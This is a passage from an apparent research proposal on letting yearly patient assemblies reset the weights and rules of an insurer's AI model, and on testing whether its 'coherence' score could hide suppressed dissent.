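2. In the other half, a new assembly would meet every year. It would see what the model had predicted and what larger surveys had found, question patients and staff, and reset the weights. It could also add a missing group or change the rule.

Resetting the weights can change the coherence score even when behaviour stays the same. In the earlier example, replacing the patient's weights with the assistant's lowers coherence from 0.76 to 0.69. The researchers should therefore calculate each year's results under both the old and the new weights. An assembly can legitimately choose weights that express what its members value, but the members would need to distinguish these from estimates of how strongly people influence one another, because a vote cannot make an estimate accurate.

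The researchers should choose measures of success that do not depend on coherence. They could ask whether affected people accept the rule after hearing the main arguments against it, whether they feel free to refuse it, and how often objections lead to a reply or a change. They could also report Farzulla's consenting share, using stakes that participants agreed on beforehand. Patients should be able to answer without the insurer learning who they are.

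Before the trial, the researchers could use the simulation to check whether coherence detects domination. They would simulate patients who reject the rule but keep quiet when complaining becomes harder. If making it harder to complain increased coherence while the share of patients who rejected the rule stayed the same, the insurer should not use coherence as a measure of success.

The model would also have to predict views more accurately than the simplest forecast, that next year's views will match this year's. If it did not, the assemblies could continue without it. Annual assemblies would be hard to justify if they gave patients no more influence than a single assembly and their rules were no more acceptable. The insurer would need to commit in advance to following the assemblies' rules throughout the trial. Otherwise, members could change every weight in the simulation and still have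 no power over the assistant.
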